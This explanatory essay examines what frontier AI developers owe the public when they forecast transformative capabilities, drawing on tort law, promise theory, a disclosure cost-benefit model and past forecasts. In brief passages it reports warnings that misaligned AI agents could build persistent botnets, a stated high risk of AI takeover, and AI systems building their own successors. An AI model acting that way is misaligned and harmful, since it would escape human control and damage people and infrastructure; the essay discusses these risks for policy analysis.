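# What frontier AI developers owe the public when they forecast transformative capability

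## What do frontier AI developers forecast, and what could they owe because of it?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also publish forecasts of what AI will soon be able to do, from curing diseases to designing the next generation of AI systems. A company that makes such a forecast is also working to make it come true, and it has evidence that outsiders mostly lack.

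In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer and that the work of preventing harm needed time to keep up. On 9 November the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* page described as its most capable models for daunting technical work. The next day it launched the roadshow for its stock market flotation, a round of meetings to present its shares to investors.

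The two statements do not flatly contradict each other. Amodei had added that progress would "still seem fast", and The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explained that his proposal did not involve halting training or technical progress. But if a company tells the public that its technology is advancing faster than the means of making it safe, does it owe people its evidence, a change in its conduct, or nothing beyond what the law already requires? In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the critic Dave Karpf (2026) observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all.

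### Forecasts, targets, warnings and measurements

People use "forecast" for at least four kinds of statement. Each kind is true or false under different conditions, so it matters which one a company has made.

A forecast is a claim that AI systems will or may reach some ability by some time. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* forecast that, if the current trend holds, AI systems could be capable in 2027 of tasks that take a person weeks. The trend is in the length of tasks that a system can complete on its own at least half the time, measured by the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic estimated that this length was about 12 hours in early 2026 and was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, it would double three times in a year and reach about 96 hours, more than two working weeks, by early 2027, which supports the forecast.

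It is less clear what would make the forecast false. Systems that still failed at week-long tasks at the end of 2027 would count heavily against it, but Anthropic wrote "could", gave no probability and made the claim conditional on the trend. Even if the forecast came true, there might be no test long enough to confirm it, because METR, the organisation that runs these measurements, had already placed one of Anthropic's models at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks.

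A target is a date by which a company says it intends to reach a capability. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*, reported in September that OpenAI hopes to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028. This target expresses an intention, which is false if OpenAI has no such plan, and an expectation, which is false if the system does not exist by that date. Missing the date would not show that anyone had lied. Unlike most forecasters, OpenAI can improve its chances of being right, either by moving staff and computing power to the project or by settling for an easier definition of "researcher". OpenAI itself announced that it had met the earlier goal, the "research intern", and without an agreed test it could also be the judge of whether it has met the next one.

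Warnings are harder to check. The Indian Express reported that Amodei warned in his September essay that, within six to 12 months, sufficiently powerful misaligned agents could create persistent botnets and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, a misaligned one pursues ends its makers did not intend, and a botnet is a network of hijacked computers.) That window runs from March to September 2027. If no such attack happens by then, the warning may still have been correct, since people may have taken precautions, perhaps because they heard it. Good evidence that no system of the period had the ability would refute it. Warnings without a date can't be tested even in that way. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted one from Amodei's January essay, which said that humanity was "about to be handed almost unimaginable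 power". It is fairer to judge such statements by the evidence their author had at the time than by whether the disaster came.

A measurement describes what systems do now. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) contains several, based on the company's own research work. OpenAI estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The accuracy of that figure depends on how OpenAI estimated the human hours and what it counted as success. The figure is also an average across kinds of work with very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks in writing code for the software that serves finished models to users. The figure could already be checked, but outsiders would have difficulty doing so because OpenAI holds the records.

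Anthropic extrapolated its 2027 forecast from past measurements, but a forecast begins to resemble a target when the company making it is spending heavily to achieve it. OpenAI seems aware of this. It attached a note to its figures asking readers not to take them as a sign that it intends to pursue full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds its own successors. Yet it has also set a date for an automated AI researcher. The two positions are compatible if people continue to choose the direction of the research, but readers can only see that if they know how the company uses its terms.

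### The terms, and who sees the evidence first

A transformative capability is an ability of AI systems that would change science, the economy or security on the scale of an industrial revolution. This definition sets no exact threshold, so reasonable people could disagree about whether such a capability had arrived. Most proposals for regulation are based on danger instead. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could pose severe risks to public safety. A system that cured most major diseases would be transformative whether or not it was dangerous. A system could also be dangerous without being transformative, for example if it helped a non-expert make a chemical weapon but left the economy much as it was.

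AI research automation is the use of AI systems to develop new AI systems. It comes in degrees, as OpenAI's percentages illustrate. Recursive self-improvement is the most extreme form, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work.

Companies define recursive self-improvement differently. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that can design and develop its own successor fully autonomously, and says that this has not happened and is not inevitable. OpenAI uses it for the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems, which is already under way by OpenAI's own figures. Amodei's position is between the two. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported that he thinks the process is "starting to happen" but not yet in fully autonomous form. A prediction of recursive self-improvement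 by 2028 would therefore be startling under Anthropic's definition but would describe something already happening under OpenAI's.

Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model before or without public release. Anthropic's chart of its engineers' output marks both when staff gained access to Claude Mythos Preview and when it was released. In such an interval, employees learn what a model can do by working with it daily, while everyone else still judges the field by older products.

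Developers see the evidence first partly for this reason and partly because some of it has no public counterpart. Outsiders can test a released model, but they cannot observe how much it speeds up a laboratory's work, and Anthropic itself says that public benchmarks do not show this. Slower releases could widen the gap. Elon Musk, whose company xAI also builds frontier models, said in response to Amodei's essay that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That kind of slowdown would make the public safer from the newest models but less informed about them.

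A developer knows better than anyone what its unreleased model did last week, but forecasters disagree about whether it also knows better than others what models will do in three years.

### Where an obligation could come from

A developer might owe something because a statute requires it, because the company promised it, or because morality demands it.

A statute binds a company whether or not the company agrees, but only on the matters it covers. Securities law, for example, governs what a company tells the people it is selling shares to, so it applies to Anthropic's prospectus.

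Making a promise binds a company to keep it. In his essay, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, to check its safety practices and report incidents. Outlook India described this as the one step of his plan that Anthropic would take on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that his company would also provide such access. Other statements only sound like promises. Read strictly, Anthropic was forecasting its own behaviour when it wrote in June that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if means of verification existed and other leading developers also slowed down.

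Vagueness can also weaken a promise. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI said it would rather never build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) than build it in a way that surrenders humanity's control over its future. It called this a commitment that every frontier laboratory should be willing to make. But Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the company did not say where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance or what would follow a breach. Without those details, it would be hard to show that anyone had broken the commitment.

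Moral obligations rest on facts about the situation, such as who can foresee a harm and who is contributing to it, so they can exist without a law or a pledge. Amodei (2026) gave one such fact in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. A developer who believes this cannot treat the harms it warns about as events it has no influence over. How much it owes the public as a result is open to argument, and courts will not settle the question.

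Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how legal duties, promises and moral obligations can differ. Google had committed to the Biden White House to publish reports for all significant new public releases of its models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* recounts that in 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published information about the model's safety tests. The commitment was a promise, not a statutory duty. Whether Google broke it is open to dispute, because on one reading it set no deadline and a late report would satisfy it. The moral complaint does not depend on that reading, because for weeks the public could not tell whether Google had tested the model for dangerous abilities at all.

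A company that only makes a forecast promises even less than Google did. Amodei's warning about botnets doesn't commit Anthropic to any action, so any duty Anthropic has because of it would have to come from statute or morality.

What developers owe also depends on whom they owe it to. The public would bear the risks without being asked. Governments need time to write rules and prepare defences. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that the company wanted lawmakers to hear about recursive self-improvement early. Investors are putting money behind a company's forecasts, and workers may be choosing a trade that the same company expects to automate.

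These groups do not all need the same information. If a model can explain a new route to a biological weapon, there is a strong case for telling biosecurity officials at once but a weak one for telling everybody. The groups' interests can also conflict. OpenAI published its models' scores on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, while noting that the figures were competitively sensitive. Such disclosure may serve the public at some cost to shareholders.

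### Disclosing a forecast and acting on it

A duty to disclose requires a company to tell others what it expects and why. A useful disclosure includes a date, a probability, the evidence behind them, and some account of what would prove the forecast wrong. A duty to act requires the company to behave differently because of the forecast, for instance by adding safeguards, delaying a release or pausing training. Anderljung and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, treated the two separately. They proposed reporting requirements that would let regulators see into the development of frontier models, and mechanisms to make developers comply with safety standards. Under those standards, the results of a risk assessment would determine whether and how a company could release a model.

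A company can meet either the duty to disclose or the duty to act without meeting the other. It could publish alarming figures and change nothing, or shelve a model without telling anyone why. OpenAI has both disclosed and acted. It published its figures on research automation, and in September 2026 it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called "a real competitive cost".

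Disclosure is the easier duty to defend, because people can support it without agreeing that the forecast is right. Someone who thinks talk of recursive self-improvement is hype has as much use for the underlying data as someone who fears it. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, similarly argued in Transformer that asking companies for the information needed to check their claims is different from telling them what to do. OpenAI partly accepts this, and argues that laboratories should be required to track and report indicators of recursive self-improvement.

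If developers owed the public only a warning, a company could issue one, carry on as before and consider its obligation met. A duty to act would prevent that, but it is much more demanding. It requires a judgement that the forecast is sound enough to justify the sacrifice, and its benefits depend on what competitors do. Anthropic maintains that a pause by a single laboratory would mainly change which laboratory is ahead.

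The distinction also helps in judging what Anthropic did in the autumn. Amodei's sentence about slowing the pace was a recommendation to the industry, including his own company, rather than a forecast or a promise. He did promise access for evaluators, and the release of Claude Fable 5.2 did not in itself break that promise. Whether the release went against his recommendation depends on how fast Anthropic would otherwise have moved, which cannot be determined from the company's announcement of the model.

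## Why would a forecast create a duty to the public?

Predicting an event does not usually make anyone responsible for it. A meteorologist who forecasts a storm does not have to pay for the damage. If AI developers owe the public something when they make forecasts, it must be because of other facts about them. They have evidence that others lack, they are building what they predict, people plan around what they say, and the people who would bear the risks have had little say. Each of these facts supports a different duty.

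### Knowing what others cannot

Anyone who knows of a serious danger ought to warn the people at risk if those people could not discover it themselves and warning them would require only a modest sacrifice. Frontier developers have evidence about dangerous capabilities that outsiders cannot obtain, so they ought to share it.

As a moral claim, the first premise is hard to deny. A walker who sees that a bridge has collapsed should flag down the next car, even though she didn't cause the collapse. American courts have been more cautious, as the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) illustrates. According to the lawsuit, Prosenjit Poddar told his psychologist at a university hospital in 1969 that he was going to kill a young woman, easily identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him, but they released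 him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her.

The court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a potential victim if they determine that a patient poses a serious danger, or if they should have determined it by the standards of their profession. It allowed Tarasoff's parents to pursue their claim against the therapists for failing to warn her, but not against the police. Under the common law, people generally have no duty to warn others about what a third person might do. The police knew of the threat, but this did not make them liable because they had no special relationship with Poddar or Tarasoff.

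The argument also assumes that developers know more than the public, which is true of some kinds of knowledge but not others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the AI industry, but it is less certain that developers can predict the next three years better than outsiders can. The argument therefore supports a duty to publish test results and internal measurements more than a duty to publish predictions. Outsiders could use those records to make their own forecasts.

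### Creating the danger

In *Tarasoff*, the Supreme Court of California cited the general principle that people owe a duty of care to everyone their conduct foreseeably endangers. It required a special relationship only where the danger came from someone else, as it did for the police in that case. Developers who warn about catastrophic AI are building the kind of system they warn about, so they must take reasonable care to prevent harm. Their forecasts also make it difficult for them to claim later that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

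Manufacturers are a closer comparison. In 2006 Roderick Jenks was seriously injured when he fell from the back of a golf car at a racetrack. In *Jenks v. NH Motor Speedway* (2012), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire had to decide whether the manufacturer, Textron, could have a duty to warn people about a danger after it had sold the car. Three years before the accident, a lawyer for the family of someone who had died in a similar fall had asked Textron to put a warning on the back of its cars.

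The judge let the claim proceed under a rule from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. A seller has this duty if a reasonable person in its position would warn, which depends on four conditions. The seller must know, or have reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must be able to identify the people to warn and reasonably assume that they are unaware of the risk. Those people must be able to receive the warning and act on it. The risk must be great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

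A developer that expected its next model to be good at breaking into hospital networks could meet all four conditions, since hospitals are easy to find and their security staff can install fixes. Broader warnings fit the conditions less well. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself, said in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Most listeners can do little about that except vote or campaign. The rule for manufacturers therefore best supports specific warnings to people who can act on them. It also covers products that a company has already sold, whereas a developer may be forecasting the abilities of a model it has yet to train. The developer can still change that model, so it may have a duty to make it safer as well as to warn people.

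If a published forecast can prove that a company foresaw a harm, its lawyers may advise it to stop forecasting. But not knowing about a harm doesn't always protect a company from liability. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Prods. Corp* (1973) describes how a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers liable after they had failed to test their products for adverse effects or use scientific knowledge that had been public for over 30 years.

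In *Tarasoff*, Justice Mosk concurred in the result only because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing. Unlike the majority, he thought psychiatric predictions were too unreliable for courts to hold therapists liable for failing to make one. If judges applied his view to AI, a developer that published a frightening forecast could have a duty that a competitor that published none would not have.

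### Relying on what a developer says

Someone who deliberately gets others to plan around a statement should take care that it is true, and should tell them if it turns out to be false. Developers want governments and businesses to plan around their forecasts, so they owe these audiences accuracy and prompt correction. They would owe even more if leading people to expect something amounted to promising it.

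In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave an influential account of how expectations create obligations. He thought breaking a promise was wrong for much the same reason as other ways of misleading people. One of his principles, which Lee reproduces in *Scanlon's Principle M*, applies even without a promise. Under this principle, it is wrong to get people to do something by leading them to expect a favour in return if you don't intend to do the favour and can foresee that they will suffer a significant loss.

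Scanlon's Principle F covers promises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), it applies when A intentionally leads B to expect that A will do something, knowing that B wants to be assured of it. A must be trying to give B that assurance and have good reason to think it has worked, and both must understand the situation. A is then obliged to do what B expects, unless B agrees otherwise or A has a special justification. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) explains that Scanlon's other principles are less demanding because they allow A to warn B that the expectation is mistaken or to compensate B for any loss.

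Most capability forecasts do not meet the conditions of Principle F. Anthropic's forecast that AI systems could do week-long tasks in 2027 is mainly about technology rather than Anthropic's own conduct. OpenAI's target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028 concerns its own conduct, but few members of the public have asked for assurance that OpenAI will meet it, and some would prefer that it fail. Anthropic's conditional statement about pausing comes closer, because many people would like that assurance.

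Anthropic could answer that a prediction is not a promise. Lewinsohn's *Limited Assurance* (2021) supports this answer with the example of Jacob, whose father fears he will join the army. Jacob reassures his father without promising anything, giving reasons for staying at home that include his opposition to the war, his shin splints and his plans to attend university with the love of his life. Later the relationship ends, a friend dies in the fighting and Jacob decides to enlist. Lewinsohn argues that Jacob met the conditions of Principle F but does not owe it to his father to stay at home, so the principle must be wrong. A company that explains why it expects to pause may also find that its reasons change.

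This is a good objection to a duty to do what one predicted. But even if Jacob is free to enlist, he shouldn't let his father keep making plans based on a belief Jacob knows is false. Likewise, a developer that no longer believes its 2027 forecast should say so, especially if people are choosing careers because of it. Philosophers disagree about whether someone must have lost something before they can complain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Scanlon thought a broken promise could wrong someone who had lost nothing by it, while Judith Jarvis Thomson's theory requires a loss. If Thomson's standard applied to forecasts, a student who gave up a degree in translation because of one could complain, but a reader who had merely believed something false could not.

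### A say in the decision

People who face a grave risk have a claim to help decide whether to take it. A developer that forecasts catastrophe is, by its own account, helping to expose almost everyone to such a risk. Even a truthful and careful developer fails to respect that claim if it makes the decision alone. The public cannot take part without knowing what the developer expects, so the developer owes them at least that information.

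Scanlon's general moral theory gives some support to the claim that a forecast can create a duty to the public. He thought an act was wrong if principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. Christiano said that if companies developed AI in the fastest and easiest way, the chance of an AI takeover would be something like a coin flip. It seems reasonable to reject a principle that lets a company risk people's lives at anything like those odds without telling them.

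The claim needs limits, though, because most decisions affect other people. A supermarket can ruin a small shop by opening next door, but the shopkeeper doesn't get a vote on whether it opens. The claim is more plausible when the harm would be severe and irreversible and people could not avoid it. Even then, giving everyone a veto would be unworkable, because people disagree about AI. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% said they were worried about generative AI and 17% were pessimistic, while 27% were optimistic and 11% excited.

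Democracies usually settle such disagreements through elected governments. Developers' duty is therefore mainly to give voters and legislators usable forecasts while they can still affect the outcome. Bommasani and colleagues argue that evidence-based policy should draw on predictions as well as observed harms, so governments need not wait for the harm to occur.

### Must a developer act as if its forecast were true?

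Critics sometimes accuse developers of not believing their own warnings. They argue that a company must change course if it thinks disaster is likely, and that it is either insincere or irrational if it carries on.

This argument is about consistency and doesn't assume that the company owes anyone anything, so it is a weak basis for a duty to the public. The company could become consistent by withdrawing the warning and carrying on, which would help nobody. A company that sincerely but carelessly believed there was no danger would be consistent from the start.

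The duty this argument implies is also too strong. A family that thinks there is a 5% chance of a fire should buy a smoke alarm, but it doesn't need to move out. Similarly, a developer should act in proportion to the probability of a disaster and to how much its actions would reduce that probability.

A company can fully believe its own warning and still see no safety benefit in stopping, if it thinks that its absence would change nothing. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* quotes Anthropic's claim that a slowdown which let the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe". Suppose a company puts the chance of disaster at 20% whether it builds a system or leaves the work to its rivals. Stopping would then make no difference to safety. If its rivals are so careless that the chance would rise to 25% without it, the company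 has a reason to continue. But if its participation is speeding up a race, and the chance would fall to 15% without it, it should stop. These figures are also forecasts, and the company has a financial interest in which of them people believe, so it should give its evidence for them too.

Some philosophers would object to settling the matter by such a calculation. In Bernard Williams's 1973 example, a chemist called George considers a job in weapons research that will otherwise go to a more zealous colleague. Williams denied that the consequences obviously settle what George should do, because people have a special responsibility for their own actions. Even if the calculation justifies building the system because rivals would build it anyway, it does not justify secrecy, such as hiding test results from the hospitals the system might endanger.

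### How certain does a forecast have to be?

Forecasts about AI may be too uncertain to create any duty. Christiano said that no quantitative model can give the probability of an AI takeover, and that any number is a subjective opinion. In *Tarasoff*, the American Psychiatric Association and other professional societies similarly objected that therapists predict violence too often and are wrong more often than right.

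The Supreme Court of California replied that therapists need only exercise the ordinary skill of their profession, and that hindsight alone could not prove them negligent. It also distinguished between warning a victim and confining a patient. It had recently required proof beyond reasonable doubt before the state could commit someone as a mentally disordered sex offender. A mistaken warning does less damage than a mistaken confinement, so the decision to warn requires less certainty. By the same reasoning, a developer might have to disclose a danger too improbable to justify stopping a training run.

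How improbable it could be depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability of the event, *H* the harm that preparation would avoid if it happened, and *C* the cost of disclosure. Disclosure is worthwhile when:

*p* × *H* > *C*

Suppose a developer thinks criminals might use its next model to shut down hospital networks. With six months' notice, hospitals could avoid $2 billion of harm. Disclosing the forecast would cost the developer $20 million in staff time and lost commercial advantage. Disclosure is then worthwhile if the probability of such attacks is above 1%, because 1% of $2 billion is $20 million.

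So far the calculation leaves out false alarms. If the attacks never come, hospitals will have prepared for nothing, and they may ignore the next warning. Suppose that a false alarm costs $180 million, made up of $100 million in wasted preparation and $80 million in future harm that people fail to prevent because they no longer trust warnings. Call this cost *F*. It arises only if the event does not happen, so disclosure is now worthwhile when:

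*p* × *H* > *C* + (1 − *p*) × *F*

This raises the break-even probability to about 9.2%.

| Probability of the event | Net benefit, ignoring false alarms | Net benefit, counting false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0 | −$178 million |
| 5% | $80 million | −$91 million |
| 10% | $180 million | $18 million |
| 50% | $980 million | $890 million |

At a probability of 5%, the cost of false alarms makes an otherwise worthwhile disclosure harmful. But suppose the developer told only hospital security teams and their software suppliers, and this halved the harm avoided to $1 billion but cut the cost of a false alarm to $18 million. The break-even probability would fall to about 3.7%, so a 5% risk would be worth disclosing to that smaller audience.

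The court in *Tarasoff* called unnecessary warnings "a reasonable price to pay" for the lives they might save, but it also said therapists should not routinely reveal threats, since patients carry out very few of them. Developers can protect trust by stating probabilities. If a company gives several events a 10% chance each, most of them probably won't happen, and people who know this have less reason to feel misled.

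The example also shows why a company might disclose nothing unless it had a duty to. The developer pays the $20 million, while hospitals and patients get most of the benefit. If the developer would suffer only 1% of the avoidable harm, staying silent would cost it less than disclosing, even at a probability of 50%.

### Marketing and rivals

A company that warns its product is dangerously powerful is also advertising that power. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, called Anthropic's post about AI building itself "great marketing" and linked such posts to the company's upcoming share sale. A commercial motive is a reason to be suspicious of a forecast, but doesn't make it false. The motive also strengthens the case for disclosure, since a company that only wanted attention would have little reason to publish evidence that might embarrass it.

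Outsiders could check some forecasts for exaggeration. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, proposes that before training a model, companies disclose the capability they expect it to have. Governments could compare this with the planned computing power, dataset size and training time. Past trends suggest that capability and these inputs should be roughly in proportion, so a mismatch would prompt further questions.

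Such disclosures might help competitors, which would be perverse if the forecast was that AI was already advancing too fast. Belfield acknowledges that rivals could learn a company's costs and release dates and change their own plans to beat it. He proposes that companies publish a limited account and give sensitive details only to trusted bodies such as their home governments. For example, a company could tell the public whether its security was adequate and tell the government exactly what standard it had reached. He thinks this would take little extra work because companies already need most of the information to plan a training run.

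Sharing the evidence only with officials would protect the technical details better than it would protect the forecast. Learning that a leading developer expects a breakthrough could encourage others to pursue it, including rival governments. But OpenAI has publicly announced its 2028 target, so its competitors already have that encouragement. Companies that publicise their ambitions cannot easily argue that it would be too dangerous to give officials the evidence behind them. The US constitution limits compelled speech, but companies may have a moral duty to share this evidence even where the law could not force them to.

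### When biologists acted on their own forecast

Scientists have sometimes restrained their work because of a danger they had predicted but not observed. In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumour viruses might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer. Paul Berg postponed an experiment of his own of this kind. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers around the world to defer the experiments that most worried the group. Berg and his colleagues admitted that they had little evidence about the actual hazards.

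In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk, but that some experiments should wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976. The feared epidemics did not occur, and the NIH later relaxed the rules. The biologists had disclosed their forecast and acted on it, which delayed their research for a fairly short time.

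AI developers would find it harder to do the same. Berg and his colleagues could list the experiments that concerned them, and laboratories could contain the organisms. But AI developers train general systems, and Belfield points out that these may develop unexpectedly during training. Many of the biologists also depended on public grants, so the NIH could enforce its guidelines by withholding money. AI companies depend on investors and customers, who may go elsewhere if a company delays.

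Asilomar is also a poor model for giving the public a say, because nearly everyone who took part in the decision was an expert, and many wanted to do the research. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, temporarily halted the riskier experiments in the city rather than leave the matter to Harvard and MIT. A review board of local residents spent months questioning scientists on both sides. It recommended that the work go ahead with extra safeguards, and the council agreed in early 1977.

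## How do developers' forecasts shape expectations, and how accurate have they been?

In 1974 Berg and his colleagues predicted a danger, and laboratories around the world changed what they did before anyone knew whether the prediction was right. Predictions of success can also change what people do. If enough people believe a technology is coming, investors fund it, students train for it and governments prepare for it, which makes it more likely to arrive. Scholars call the study of this process the sociology of expectations.

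### How a promise becomes a requirement

One of the field's main ideas is that promises about a technology turn into requirements. Van Lente argued this in *Promising technology* (1993), with examples including the worldwide race to develop high-definition television.

A developer first makes a general promise, for example that a new technique will transform medicine. Funders, customers and regulators become interested and ask what it means for them, so the promise comes to include details such as a level of performance and a date. People then judge the developer by those details. If it meets them, it gains credibility and more support. If it falls short, its backers may tolerate the gap at first, but eventually they ask for changes or leave. The developer revises its promise in light of the result, and the cycle begins again.

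Moore's law is a familiar example of a forecast that came true partly because an industry treated it as a deadline. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. He was extrapolating a trend that nobody was obliged to follow, but chipmakers and their suppliers planned their products around it. By the 1990s the industry was publishing roadmaps of the advances it needed to stay on schedule. A company that fell behind risked losing customers to one that kept up.

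In *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argued that expectations help create the future they describe, because they guide researchers' work, make it seem legitimate and attract investment. Expectations matter most when there is no product to judge. In *A Sociology of Expectations*, Brown and Michael (2003) gave the example of clinical biotechnology, where ventures needed continued investment before anyone had shown that the treatments were useful. They also noted that failed expectations had sometimes badly damaged the credibility of whole professions and industries.

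Some technologies fail even when people believe in them. European governments and companies spent heavily on HD-MAC, an analogue standard for high-definition television, and abandoned it in 1993 as digital television overtook it. The theory explains why people act on a forecast, but they can't use it to judge whether the forecast is any good.

### Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI"

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei wrote that what he called powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

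Anthropic stated the forecast more firmly in March 2025, when it sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. It cited the essay and wrote, "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". These systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a person can, work alone on tasks that might last weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

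Amodei himself was less definite that month. He told the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that AI of this kind was two, three or maybe four years away, and that he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). His range, from about March 2027 to March 2029, began roughly where the company's ended. Officials who read only the submission would have seen an earlier date and no probability.

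Anthropic then recommended that the United States prepare by building another 50 gigawatts of dedicated power by 2027, tightening its controls on chip exports and speeding up security clearances for people in the industry. When the administration published its plan in July 2025, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission, and welcomed the commitment to faster permits for data centres and energy. This does not show that the forecast persuaded anyone, because the administration already favoured building more power stations and other groups gave advice on a similar premise. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, for example, cited forecasts that a weak form of artificial general intelligence (AGI), able to do much of the mental work that people do on computers, could emerge as early as 2026.

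It is also hard to say how much money the forecast brought in. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reported in June 2026 that a recent funding round had valued Anthropic at close to $1 trillion, but those investors were backing its existing products as well as its forecast.

The link between money and expectations is clearer in AI research automation. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) mentioned that a start-up called Recursive Superintelligence had just raised $500 million to automate AI research. He cited such investment as one reason to expect progress, since companies with hundreds of billions of dollars were now pursuing the same goal. His reasoning is sound but partly circular, because investors fund the work in the expectation that it will succeed.

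*What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, set out a test for Anthropic's forecast. Redwood would consider the forecast clearly false if, at the start of July 2027, AI systems obviously could not do any of three things: automate AI research, automate most remote scientific research within a company, or do the vast majority of office jobs that people can do remotely. It also asked Anthropic to admit the error if that happened.

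Such pressure can be useful, because it discourages careless forecasts, but it can also tempt a developer to hurry towards the date.

### What the public and its representatives expect

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was moving too fast, and people had little confidence in either political party to manage it (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026). About eight in ten thought the government should prioritise protecting workers and keeping AI under human control (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026).

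ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos surveyed more than 2,500 Americans in October. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reported that 57% thought AI was bad for society and 42% good. Respondents were evenly divided about its effect on themselves, with 50% calling it good and 49% bad. Asked about the risks of AI's growth, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 33% saw a high risk of human extinction.

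The polls can't show how much of this concern comes from developers' forecasts. People have seen news of AI hacking and may have used AI products at work, but nobody has experienced human extinction, so those who think it likely must rely on argument or somebody else's prediction. They also choose whom to believe. President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 40% of Democrats. The polls also don't measure how probable people think extinction is, because one person may call a 5% chance high and another may not.

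*Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the same poll from iDNES.cz, said that 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. It also said that some Republican candidates in the November elections were distancing themselves from his policy, especially his support for data centres.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos, a model it had already built, posed serious cybersecurity risks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traced a June executive order on AI to that announcement. The administration reportedly finished the order's last requirement, a voluntary framework for developers of frontier models, in early August but did not publish it. Anthropic's 2025 forecast had led it to ask mainly for more power stations, chip controls and testing. Officials appear to have responded to its evidence about Mythos within two months, perhaps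 because they did not have to trust a prediction.

### Ninety per cent of the code

At the CFR event in March 2025, Amodei also said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code "in three to six months". He added that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI was writing essentially all of it.

Amodei's six-month forecast period ended in September 2025. He had not said whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, he was probably far off. The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to assess the forecast. Claude gave it an F and, citing industry surveys, estimated that AI generated only 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's reading of surveys is weak evidence, but in October Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) also found software engineers sceptical of such claims.

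Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* applied the forecast only to Anthropic, a more generous reading. Drawing on public statements and private conversations with employees, it estimated that AI was writing about 50% of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code. Some teams had reached 90%, but most had not. Redwood concluded that the forecast had probably failed.

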